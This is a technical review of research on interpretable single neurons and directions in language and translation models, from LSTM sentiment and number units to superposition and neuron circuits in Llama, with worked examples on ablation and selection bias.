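Much of the interest in this work came from the hope of correcting gender bias. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she". In September 2018, Bau and colleagues found that Google Translate rendered the Turkish for "o is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". Google later began to offer both versions in such cases. In the MIT News article *Putting neural networks under the microscope* (2019), Belinkov suggested that researchers might trace the neurons responsible for gender and use them to reduce such biases, though he said the work was "still a work in progress".

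With the five best neurons, gender changed in only 21% of cases. The test covered words with grammatical gender in general, not just words for people, so this rate may not apply to biased translations. Even if it did, about four in five would keep the wrong gender.

Changing the gender of most Spanish nouns means finding a synonym of the other gender, and often there isn't a good one. In one example printed by Bau and colleagues, the system had to make "Las partes interesadas" masculine by replacing the feminine noun "partes", which has no masculine form. It wrote "Los partidos interados", in which "partidos" means political parties and "interados" is not a Spanish word. It did better with "Questions relating to information", where it replaced the feminine "Cuestiones" with "Temas", a masculine noun for "topics". Words for professions may be easier to change because they usually have both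 forms, such as "doctor" and "doctora", but Bau and colleagues did not test them separately.

They suspect that gender is hard to control because the network spreads it over many neurons. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) repeats this explanation and adds that the same adjective endings can agree with the gender of a person or the grammatical gender of a thing. A neuron selected because it predicts feminine endings may therefore respond more to words like "islands" than to whether a doctor is a woman.

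The distributed code may also have a simpler cause. A network can often infer the tense of an English verb from its ending, but nothing in the spelling of "island" indicates that its Spanish translation is feminine, so the network has to learn gender noun by noun. That would explain the low rate for gender but not the low rate for number, which English nouns mark with an ending.

Better control of gender neurons would solve only part of the bias problem, because the translator would still need to know the right gender. Bau and colleagues assume this would come from elsewhere, such as information about the person. When the source sentence doesn't specify gender, there may be no right answer.

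In 2021, Sajjad and colleagues still listed debiasing as a possible use of neuron control. Translation researchers have also tried giving the system more surrounding text. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (Gete and Etchegoyhen, 2024) found that this made translations of feminine terms much more accurate, but that such systems could still maintain or even amplify the bias. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) returns to neurons and adds gender-neutral wording as a third category. It switches off the neurons it identifies and tests whether a language model can rewrite a sentence in the desired form without changing its meaning. This comes closer to the original aim than changing "partes" to "partidos" did, but the task is rewriting, not translation.

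### Thousands of neurons for a language

Later work has also used neurons to control which language a model writes in. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) examined transformers that translate when prompted. For each of six languages, the researchers selected the 1,000 neurons whose high values best indicated that language and the 1,000 whose low values best indicated it. In the model for which the study lists overlaps, any two languages shared fewer than 5% of these neurons.

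The researchers then asked the models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. The table shows the effect on Llama-2-7b, which has about seven billion weights, for 100 sentences per language.

| Neurons set | Outputs in that language, before and after (%) | BLEU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0 → 66 | 2.6 → 17.7 |
| Spanish | 4 → 77 | 3.3 → 16.6 |
| French | 1 → 58 | 4.1 → 21.5 |
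| Chinese | 1 → 76 | 1.0 → 11.5 |
| Japanese | 0 → 58 | 0.3 → 10.4 |

In one example, the model repeated a sentence in English before the intervention and translated it afterwards. But asking for German worked much better: 96% of outputs were in German, and the BLEU score was 32.8. Setting the German neurons as well lowered BLEU to 24.4, so the intervention harms the translation even when it pushes the model toward the requested language.

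An explicit request for a language also overrode most conflicting interventions. When the prompt named German, setting the Spanish neurons produced Spanish in only 1% of cases. The Chinese neurons were an exception and turned 96% of the requested Japanese translations into Chinese.

For German, the success rate in a Llama model with 13 billion weights was 22%, a third of the rate in the smaller Llama model. In XGLM, a model with 564 million weights, setting the German neurons raised the share of German output to 38%, but BLEU stayed at zero. The model tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of translating. Measuring only whether the output has the desired property can therefore be misleading, which is also a reason to read the 67% for tense together with the drop in BLEU.

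These interventions use 2,000 neurons, whereas Bau and colleagues used one to five. Setting more neurons raised the success rate only up to a point, after which the text became incoherent.

### Directions instead of neurons

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, returned to tense, number and gender but did not rely on single neurons. They argue that changing a neuron in a language model often affects unrelated concepts as well. Instead, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction, called a feature, can involve many neurons and tends to have a clearer meaning than any one of them.

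One study examined two transformers, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, in 23 languages. The same feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. The researchers then set features for tense, number and gender by hand while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish (except gender in Turkish, which lacks it). They report that this changed the models' output precisely, with few side effects on other concepts.

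*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also uses features, along with changes to whole layers, to study how multilingual models commit to an output language. It uses features rather than neurons for a similar reason: a feature is more likely to respond to a single interpretable condition.

Features do not separate grammatical properties completely either. Brinkmann and colleagues found that singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of properties. They attribute this to words such as the French "il", which is both masculine and singular. Many languages express gender and number in the same ending, so separate features for the two are less useful to a network trained on those languages.

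## What the cases share, where they differ, and why single units arise

No two of the main cases rest on the same evidence, because research groups tested their units differently. The table compares the cases. Width is the number of units in a layer, and a dash means the studies covered so far report no such test.

| Property | Network and width | How researchers found the unit | Prediction | Ablation | Control | Replication |
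|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a quotation (Karpathy and colleagues) | Character-level language model, up to 512 | By eye, in coloured text | – | – | – | Similar neurons in 13 of 15 translation networks |
| End of a word (Hahn and Baroni) | Character-level language models, about 1,000 | Correlating every unit with word ends | F1 86–88, full layer 92–93 | – | – | Three languages |
| Number of words so far (Shi and colleagues) | Translation system, 1,000 | Regression on cell states | R² 0.89, full layer 0.98 | – | – | Similar counters in a network trained to find the middle word |
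| Favourable review (Radford and colleagues) | Character-level language model, 4,096 | L1 probe | 92.3%, full layer 92.9% | Loss of 0.5 points | Sample reviews, no success rate | Several retrained networks |
| Plural subject (Lakretz and colleagues) | Word-level language model, 650 | Zeroing each unit in turn | Accurate up to the verb | 92% falls to 48% | Part of every set of units that reversed the verb | Number units in 19 of 20 Italian models |
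| Past or present tense (Bau and colleagues) | Translation encoder, 500 | Scoring neurons against tense labels | F1 0.56 (preprint) | Only in groups of 50 | Past to present in 67% of cases | Closest matches in other networks are often their best tense neurons |

The tense row combines results from several networks. The F1 score belongs to an English-Arabic neuron, while the control experiment used an English-Spanish system.

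For quotations, word endings and sentence length, the only evidence is that a unit's activity matches the text. Researchers changed a unit and observed the output only for sentiment, number and tense.

Wherever researchers compared the best unit with the rest of its layer, they found that other units also carried information about the same property. The full layer predicts word ends, length and sentiment better than the best unit does, and the agreement model has ten further units that carry number over short distances. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, found a similar mixture in French. After "la robe avec le sac est" ("the dress with the bag is"), a model should prefer the feminine "bleue" to the masculine "bleu". They trained eight LSTMs with two layers of 650 units and zeroed each unit in turn. Each network had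 between one and five units whose removal seriously disrupted agreement, by over 40% in some constructions. The removals mostly affected feminine nouns, while agreement with masculine nouns survived, so the network either spreads masculine gender over many units or treats it as the default, as the English model does with the singular.

### Three operations called ablation

The losses in the ablation column come from three different operations. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment unit from a classifier's input and retrained the classifier, leaving the language model unchanged. This tests whether the remaining values contain enough information to classify sentiment.

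Bau and colleagues let the encoder process the whole sentence, then set chosen neurons to zero before the decoder started. This shows whether the decoder, whose weights stay fixed, depends on their output. The neurons had already influenced the rest of the encoder as usual before they were erased.

Lakretz and colleagues held a unit at zero while the network ran. The resulting loss includes the unit's influence on other units at later words, so it shows whether the network's predictions depend on the unit, directly or indirectly.

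An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Unit A is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and unit B copies A one word later. Other units add an unrelated amount d, equally likely to be −2, −0.5, 0.5 or 2. The network chooses a plural verb if 3A + B + d is positive and a singular verb if it is negative.

| Operation | What decides the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
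| None | 3A + B + d | 100% |
| Delete A from a classifier's input and retrain | B | 100% |
| Set A to zero after B has copied it | B + d | 75% |
| Hold A at zero throughout | d | 50% |

Sajjad and colleagues describe ablation as changing a neuron's value and observing the effect on the model's performance. Donnelly and Roegiest call their deletion ablation, but it does not fit that description. The half-point loss for the sentiment unit and the 44-point loss for the plural unit therefore don't show that grammatical number is more local than sentiment.

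### Why gates favour single units

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why their model represented sentiment so cleanly, and offered two guesses. One is that the LSTM's gates, which act on each unit separately, make the model more likely to encode a feature in a single unit.

Suppose a purely linear layer computes h = Wx from its input x, and the output is y = Vh. Take any rotation matrix R, which satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Replace W with RW and V with VRᵀ:

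h′ = RWx = Rh

y′ = VRᵀRWx = VWx = y

The output is the same for every input, but each unit now holds a mixture of the old units' values. A property that one unit encoded can now be spread over all of them. If training depends only on the output, neither version is better.

A forget gate removes this freedom because it multiplies each unit's memory by its own number. Suppose one unit holds the subject's number n and another holds a value q that the network no longer needs. Forget gates of 1 and 0 turn (n, q) into (n, 0), as required. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the two units hold

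(n − q)/√2 and (n + q)/√2

Both values now depend on q. Setting both gates to 0 is the only way to remove q from both units, but it also erases n. With n = 1 and q = 0.4, the rotated units hold 0.42 and 0.99, and forgetting q should leave 0.71 in each. A gate can't raise 0.42 to 0.71 because it multiplies the unit's value by a number between 0 and 1.

The network could still add the missing 0.28 through the input gate. But the right amount depends on q, so the network would have to recompute it each time, a step that a single-unit code avoids.

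Gates make it convenient, but not necessary, to store each property in its own unit. If a network always keeps and discards two properties, n and q, together, their forget gates have the same value, and a rotated code that mixes them across units works just as well. Ten units with identical gates could also hold ten copies of n. A noun's number and gender probably have the same timing, since a network needs both until it reaches the words that agree with the noun. Unit 870, one of the French units, mattered for gender agreement mainly when the noun was plural, so it did not completely separate gender from number.

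Hahn and Baroni's results support a role for gates. The best single unit tracked word ends far better in their LSTMs than in plain recurrent networks, although the gap between full layers was much smaller. Plain networks also apply tanh to each unit separately, but tanh is almost linear for small values (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), so these networks can come close to the linear case. The comparison does not isolate the effect of gates, though. Karpathy and colleagues found that plain networks also predict text less well than LSTMs, and a weaker network may have less interpretable units for other reasons.

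Even with gates, some information is not aligned with single units. Bau and colleagues' SVCCA method ranks directions, which can combine many neurons. In one English-Spanish encoder, the identity of the current word accounted for 55% to 90% of the variance in nine of the ten highest-ranked directions. They suggest that information about a word spreads over many neurons because a word has many linguistic properties, while its position in the sentence is simple enough for a few neurons to represent.

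Gates also cannot be the only cause of alignment. Radford and colleagues mention that word2vec, an earlier method that learns a vector for every word, has small groups of dimensions associated with specific tasks. Word2vec has no gates, and its predictions depend only on dot products between vectors, which do not change if all the vectors rotate together.

The training procedure may also contribute to single interpretable units. Karpathy and colleagues used the optimiser RMSProp, and Radford and colleagues used a related one, Adam. Both adjust the step size for each weight separately, so training can depend on the unit axes even where the function the trained network computes does not. To separate this effect from that of the gates, researchers could train an LSTM whose gates act on a fixed rotation of its memory, then check whether the readable codes align with the original axes or the rotated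 ones.

### Useful information need not sit on one unit

Radford and colleagues also guessed that sentiment helps a lot with prediction because it is such an important part of a review. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The Amazon reviews in their training text averaged roughly 460 bytes. If knowing the sentiment saved only 0.01 bits per byte, it would save 4.6 bits over an average review, which is more than the one bit needed to specify whether the review is favourable or unfavourable.

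This explains why the network tracks sentiment but not why it does so mostly in one unit. A code spread over 100 units would save the same 4.6 bits. Tracking a feature also doesn't always help prediction so continuously. A subject's number matters mostly at the verb, yet some of the most clearly local units in the table track it.

Usefulness does help to explain which properties appear at all. Radford and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, most commonly romance and fantasy, to preserve the exact sentiment of a review. An encoder that takes in only English developed a neuron for the gender of Spanish nouns because that information was necessary for decoding.

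### One value held for a long time

A single number can express each property in the table. Quotation, sentiment, subject number and tense each divide the text roughly in two. Word count has many values, but they lie on one scale. By contrast, a single number could not conveniently represent which of 50,000 words the network has just received.

Networks also have to retain some properties across several words. Lakretz and colleagues provide the best evidence that this matters, because they compared the same property in the same network over different distances. The network spreads grammatical number over at least ten units when the verb is close to the subject, but relies on two when another noun comes between them. Lakretz and colleagues attribute this split between short-range and long-range units to the computational burden of tracking number.

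Part of that burden may come from protecting a stored value. In the second layer of their model, each gate receives 650 values from the layer below and 650 from its own layer's previous state. To carry a value past another noun, a unit needs its input and forget gates set correctly at every word, which involves 2,600 weights, and each additional unit needs its own set. The networks' dependence on a few long-range units is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested whether the difficulty of training the gates is the reason.

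The French results support the same conclusion. Sukumaran and colleagues placed up to 11 words between a noun and the adjective or participle that agrees with it. When they removed the critical units, performance on the longer sentences fell to near chance.

However, single interpretable neurons can arise even when a network does not need to store information for long. Bau and colleagues' decoder uses attention, so the encoder does not need to carry a verb's tense to the end of the sentence, but it still has a tense neuron. Another example is the month neuron that Dalvi and colleagues found, which responds to individual words.

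A noun phrase is an intermediate case, because it usually lasts only a few words. Bau and colleagues tested how accurately single neurons in each of their 15 translation networks indicate whether a word begins a noun phrase, continues one or lies outside one. The best neuron's accuracy ranged from 64% to 79% across the networks. It is hard to judge how concentrated this information is in single neurons without knowing the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

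### Neurons that specialise in labels

In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) trained a single-layer LSTM with 50 neurons to find names in text, a task that gave it little need to store information for long. The network gives each word one of nine labels. Eight labels mark the first word or a later word in the name of a person, place, organisation or miscellaneous thing, and the ninth marks words outside any name.

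The score for each label is a weighted sum of the hidden values. Neuron i therefore contributes uᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼhᵢ to the score of label j. Xin and colleagues defined the neuron's sensitivity to the label as

sᵢⱼ = mean of uᵢⱼ where the network predicts label j − mean of uᵢⱼ at all other words

Neuron 13 had a sensitivity of 1.81 to later words in a person's name, enough to multiply the odds of that label by about six if nothing else changes. Neuron 10 was sensitive only to the first word of a miscellaneous name. Neuron 17 was sensitive to both the first word of a place name and later words in a miscellaneous name. Neuron 7 was not noticeably sensitive to any label.

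Xin and colleagues then set neurons to zero one after another, in order of their sensitivity to a chosen label. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than on the others, which is a useful control because general damage to the network would have affected all the labels. Overall accuracy hardly changed, though this is less surprising if most words are not part of names. They do not specify whether the zeros also fed into the network's next step, so their ablation could match either Bau and colleagues' operation or Lakretz and colleagues'.

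Neuron 38 was among the ten most sensitive neurons both for the first word of a place name and for later words in an organisation's name. Removing it lowered accuracy on both labels, which shows that a neuron can specialise without representing only one category.

In four networks trained from different random starts, different neurons represented the labels. However, neurons that responded to the first word of one type of name generally also responded to later words in names of that type. Xin and colleagues speculate that the neurons track a name's type and where the name starts and ends, rather than the nine labels.

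These results make it harder to dismiss specialised units as products of selective reporting, because the researchers calculated the sensitivity of all 50 neurons to all nine labels. They also concluded that a single neuron was unlikely to hold all the important information about a label. This conclusion fits the idea that networks concentrate information most when they must store it for a long time, but a 50-neuron network trained on labelled names differs too much from a language model to test it.

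### How much the search contributes

The methods that revealed these units are also biased towards finding single units. An L1 penalty can give weight to one unit and none to its duplicates. Zeroing one unit at a time misses any unit whose role another can fill, and people who inspect units one by one cannot see a pattern spread over a hundred of them.

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured how much the choice of method matters in more recent language models. They calculated the overlap between two lists of top-ranked neurons by dividing the number of neurons in both lists by the number in at least one. The L1 ranking had an average overlap of 0.24 with the other methods, and the L2 ranking 0.18. Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.24 share about 39% of their neurons. The methods agree far more than random lists,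 which had an average overlap of 0.02, but they can still differ considerably in which neurons they rank highest.

Fan and colleagues also trained part-of-speech classifiers on neurons from the transformer BERT. Accuracy was 96% with 100 neurons chosen by an L1 probe and 92% with 100 random neurons. High accuracy from a selected group is therefore weak evidence that its neurons are special.

The largest worry about a search is that the best of thousands of units may look good by luck. For the sentiment unit, the possible effect is easy to calculate. The IMDB test set has 25,000 reviews, half of them favourable. A unit with no information about sentiment would get 50% right on average, with a standard deviation of

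√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25,000) = 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points

The best of 4,096 independent units of this kind would typically score about 3.6 standard deviations above average, or 50 + 3.6 × 0.32 = 51.1%. Many units in a real layer are correlated, which leaves fewer independent chances of a high score. The sentiment unit scored 92.3%, more than 130 standard deviations above 50%, so luck in searching many units does not explain its accuracy.

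This conclusion depends on the large test set. With only 100 reviews, the standard deviation of a useless unit's accuracy would be five points, and the best such unit would reach about 68% by chance.

Units identified by eye have no such protection. If an investigator looks at ten phrases, five of them in quotation marks, a unit that is on or off at random in each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the quotation marks perfectly, so about four of 4,096 such units would do so. An investigator who would also have accepted a match to brackets, verbs or names is even more likely to find one by chance.

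Karpathy and colleagues' quotation cell is unlikely to be this kind of accident, since it stayed on through about 230 characters of quoted text. But nobody can calculate how unlikely without a count of the cell's successes and failures over a large text.

Numerical cut-offs need similar care. Sukumaran and colleagues highlighted units whose removal took accuracy more than three standard deviations below the average for all removals. If the effects followed a bell curve, about two of the 1,300 units would pass this test in each condition. The size of the largest accuracy losses is therefore better evidence than the existence of units that passed.

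Ruling out luck does not show that the sentiment unit is unique, since outperforming a useless unit is a weak test and Donnelly and Roegiest found stronger competitors in the same layer. The L1 penalty does not always create a dominant unit, though. It again singled out one unit in retrained review models, but not in the music model.

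## What researchers expected of single neurons, and what transformers showed

Results from recurrent networks encouraged researchers to expect that, in larger models, training on prediction alone would produce readable neurons, important neurons would recur from one network to the next, and setting a neuron would control the output. In its 2017 post on the sentiment neuron, OpenAI said it believed the phenomenon was "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict the next step of their input. It also described the neuron as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of generated text. Bau and colleagues based their search for translation neurons on the expectation that important ones recur across networks.

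### From the sentiment neuron to GPT

OpenAI also suggested in the post that training large next-step predictors on large amounts of data might be a good way to learn useful representations, and that it was worth checking whether broader text would work as well as product reviews. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 transformer language model, fits this proposal because it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in general web text. Alec Radford was the first author of both the sentiment paper and the GPT-2 paper.

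This continuity of people and method makes influence plausible, but it does not show how much the single neuron contributed. The post argues for larger models largely because a classifier using the whole layer performed well with few labels. That argument would still hold if sentiment had been spread over a thousand units. The post also proposes models that operate on several time scales and networks that predict video frames, so it does not single out the approach that led to GPT-2. Nor does it go as far as claiming that one neuron led straight to GPT.

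Like the earlier LSTM, GPT-2 was trained to predict what comes next in a text, but it was a transformer. Its success at prediction therefore did not show whether its individual neurons would be interpretable.

### Selective units in image classifiers

An early challenge to the focus on single units came from image recognition. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, listed the sentiment neuron among several well-known selective units and asked whether selectivity predicts a unit's importance. They tested one classifier of handwritten digits and two of photographs. For each unit, they calculated

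selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then fixed units at zero, one at a time, and measured the increase in the network's loss.

In the digit classifier, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In one of the photograph classifiers it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less harm. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same design. The five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. The researchers warned that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading".

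These results do not apply directly to the sentiment unit. Morcos and colleagues tested selectivity for the classes a network had to name, and noted that they had not tested selectivity for features. Their index also requires non-negative activations, which their networks had. A sentiment unit that averaged 0.05 for favourable reviews and −0.05 for unfavourable ones would make the index's denominator zero, although its sign would be highly informative.

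Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring how much removing a unit lowered accuracy on each class. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

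These losses barely show in the averages because there are so many classes. An average fall of 0.2 points across 365 equally large classes amounts to about 73 points in total, and youth hostels and bedrooms alone account for 38 of them. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of removing a unit. Each class had 200 test images, so if a removal changed one answer in ten at random, half for better and half for worse, the worst class would typically lose six or seven points. But a loss of 23 points is far larger, and the affected classes also match what the unit responds to.

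Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much removing it hurts overall performance, but they found that it predicts the damage to the worst-affected class well, so their results are compatible with the earlier study. The plural unit that Lakretz and colleagues found had a similarly narrow role, since removing it greatly hurt performance only on some sentences with plural subjects.

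### Three features in two units

Selective units can matter even if they are uncommon. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues proposed that a cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions.

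Suppose a layer has two units and the network needs to track three features of a text, namely web addresses (A), recipes (B) and chess notation (C). It can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. The next layer recovers a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction entry by entry, adding the results and replacing any negative total with zero.

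| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can represent three features as long as only one feature is present at a time. When two are present, each appears at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out.

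The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and ignore C. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, this local code has an average squared error of p, because it always misses C. The shared code makes errors only when features occur together, and its average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 for the local code and 0.00015 for the shared one. At p = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.56, so the local code is slightly better.

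The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained behaved similarly. When five features were all usually present, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important in one dimension each and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

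This may explain why the early readable units tended to represent the properties they did. Every review has a sentiment, and every character is either inside or outside a quotation, so these properties are relevant nearly all the time and would constantly interfere with anything that shared their units. Rare topics can share units with little interference. This explanation is extrapolated from toy networks that have no gates and do not process sequences.

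Superposition also makes setting a neuron's value a less reliable way to control the model. Suppose the text is a recipe, so the two units hold −0.5 and 0.87. Setting unit 1 to 1, its value for a web address, switches on A but also reduces the recovered value of B from 1 to 0.25. Someone who checked only for web addresses in the output would miss the drop in B.

### A memory without gates of its own

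A transformer differs from an LSTM in where it keeps information. At each token, it has a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds the output of two blocks to that list. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each token separately. For layer i, the rule is

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention block and m is the output of the MLP.

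The residual stream has none of the gates that make it easier to keep separate properties in separate units of an LSTM. A layer can erase a value from the stream only by adding its negative, which works as well along a diagonal direction as along the axis of one unit. The rotation argument for a purely linear layer therefore largely applies here, and there is no strong reason for a property to line up with a single unit.

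The hidden layer inside each MLP is different because it applies a nonlinear function to each value separately, so rotating the values would change the network's output. Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis and generally reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but superposition works against that alignment, so the neurons may still not be interpretable.

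### Sentiment as a direction

Researchers can therefore look for directions in the residual stream. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) is the 2023 version of the transformer study in which ablation cut sentiment accuracy to 62%. The team used five methods to search for a sentiment direction. In the simplest, they grouped the activations for 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters and took the line between their centres.

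In the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, all five methods gave similar sentiment directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0; random directions scored no more than 0.024. A sentiment neuron is a sentiment direction with all its weight on a single unit, but these five directions were each spread across many dimensions, as expected in a space without privileged axes.

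The researchers also tested whether the direction affects the model's answers. They took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In a single layer of a transformer with 1.4 billion weights, they moved only the value along the sentiment direction from one phrase to the other. The best direction reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases. The direction from the two clusters reversed it in 14.8%, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

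The best method had an advantage because it chose its direction by how much the swap changed the output. Tigges and colleagues warn that this method may overfit or push activations outside their normal range. The difference between 53.5% and 14.8% shows that methods can agree fairly well on where sentiment lies but differ greatly in how well their directions control the model.

The direction also reflects negation. In phrases such as "You never fail", the value at the negated word began as negative and became positive in later layers. With the direction from the two clusters, the value changed sign in 96% of 27 such examples. The model also relied more on punctuation when the relevant statement was further back. In stories that stated whether a character liked parties, changing the full stop after the statement had 0.29 times the effect of changing the statement itself. After 22 tokens of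 irrelevant text, the ratio was 1.15. The sentiment LSTM carried its estimate forward in a unit, whereas the transformer can store a summary at a full stop and retrieve it later through attention.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, asked how much of sentiment a single direction in a model's activations accounts for. They used GPT-4o to write 3,536 short texts about 221 events, with a favourable and an unfavourable outcome for each event. The texts were in four tones and for four audiences. They subtracted the activations for the unfavourable version from those for the favourable one and averaged the differences to get a shared direction.

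In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences for new events matched this direction closely, with a median cosine of 0.953 to 0.975. But in a typical pair, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

Both results can hold because averaging shrinks whatever is specific to each pair. Suppose every difference has length 1 along the shared direction and length 2 along a direction of its own. The shared part makes up 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the squared length. If the individual directions are unrelated, averaging 100 pairs shrinks the specific part from 2 to about 0.2, and the average has a cosine of 0.98 with the shared direction.

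The remaining 70% to 83% includes factual differences as well as sentiment, because the subtraction keeps both. A late notification, for example, differs from a prompt one in its facts as well as in how favourable it is. Some of the remainder does depend on tone, and a single control for sentiment leaves out at least that part. When Du and colleagues steered Llama with the parts related to tone, judges who did not know which text was which chose the steered text as the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of outputs kept the requested sentiment.

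Some studies still look for units at this level. Singh and colleagues examined 768 positions in the output of a late layer of XLM-R, a multilingual transformer trained further to recognise emotions. A few positions varied sharply for sadness, while the variation for joy was spread over many. The evidence is weak because the model recognised emotions poorly, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.44, and the researchers did not change any of the positions to test their effect.

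### Agreement in a model with 459,000 neurons

The hidden layers of the MLPs are a fairer place to test whether single neurons are readable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked there for the neurons responsible for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each. Their four sentence types included relative clauses (such as "The athlete that the managers like"), which Lakretz and colleagues had left out of their constructed tests.

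The researchers, from Transluce and Stanford University, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms, and selected the neurons that contributed most. To test whether the selection was faithful, they fixed all other neurons at their average values. To test whether it was complete, they fixed the selected neurons instead and let the rest run. Using averages avoids some of the problems with setting neurons to zero.

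Suppose the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and this difference falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average value. If the selected neurons alone restore a difference of 3.6, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If removing only the selected neurons leaves a difference of 0.4, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect selection scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

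About 200 neurons in Llama came close to perfect scores on both. That is far more than the two long-range number units in the LSTM, but a smaller share of the network, about 0.04% compared with 0.15%. The two studies also counted different things. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose individual removal did great damage, while Arora and colleagues looked for a set that could do nearly the whole task. The LSTM's two units could not have done that without the others. The count for Llama leaves out the attention blocks, which have to bring information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb.

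Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP, after its last set of weights had mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons themselves reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Some of the pessimism about neurons in transformers may therefore have come from studying the MLP's output, where the axes have no special role.

### A neuron for naming capitals

Arora and colleagues also found one neuron with a clear effect on the output. They asked a version of the same model questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital. The automatically written description of neuron 8079 in layer 23 mentioned the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

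The researchers multiplied this neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 such questions. On most, they could change the model's most probable answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This result is stronger than those of many early control experiments because the activation stayed between zero and twice its original value. Bau and colleagues needed a value of −50 for a Chinese verb, which was far outside their neuron's natural range.

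The model's answer depends on more than one neuron. For the Dallas question, the search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Because the 23 were chosen for their readable descriptions, the example does not show what the other 234 do.

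The six groups matched categories that an earlier study had found in a different model by examining learned features instead of neurons. This match supports the expectation that important parts of a network recur across models, but only at the level of concepts. It does not show that the other model contains a counterpart of neuron 8079.

### Neurons or learned features

Researchers disagree about whether neurons are still the right units to study. The main alternative is the features learned by a sparse autoencoder, which Brinkmann and colleagues studied. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with these features in Gemma-2 models with two billion and nine billion weights, using facts the models had learned.

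They measured readability by asking another language model to predict how strongly each neuron or feature would activate, then correlating the predictions with the actual values. Features from the residual stream after the MLP scored about 0.6, four times as high as neurons. Removing the selected features reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing the selected neurons. Removing a single feature had about three times the effect of removing a single neuron.

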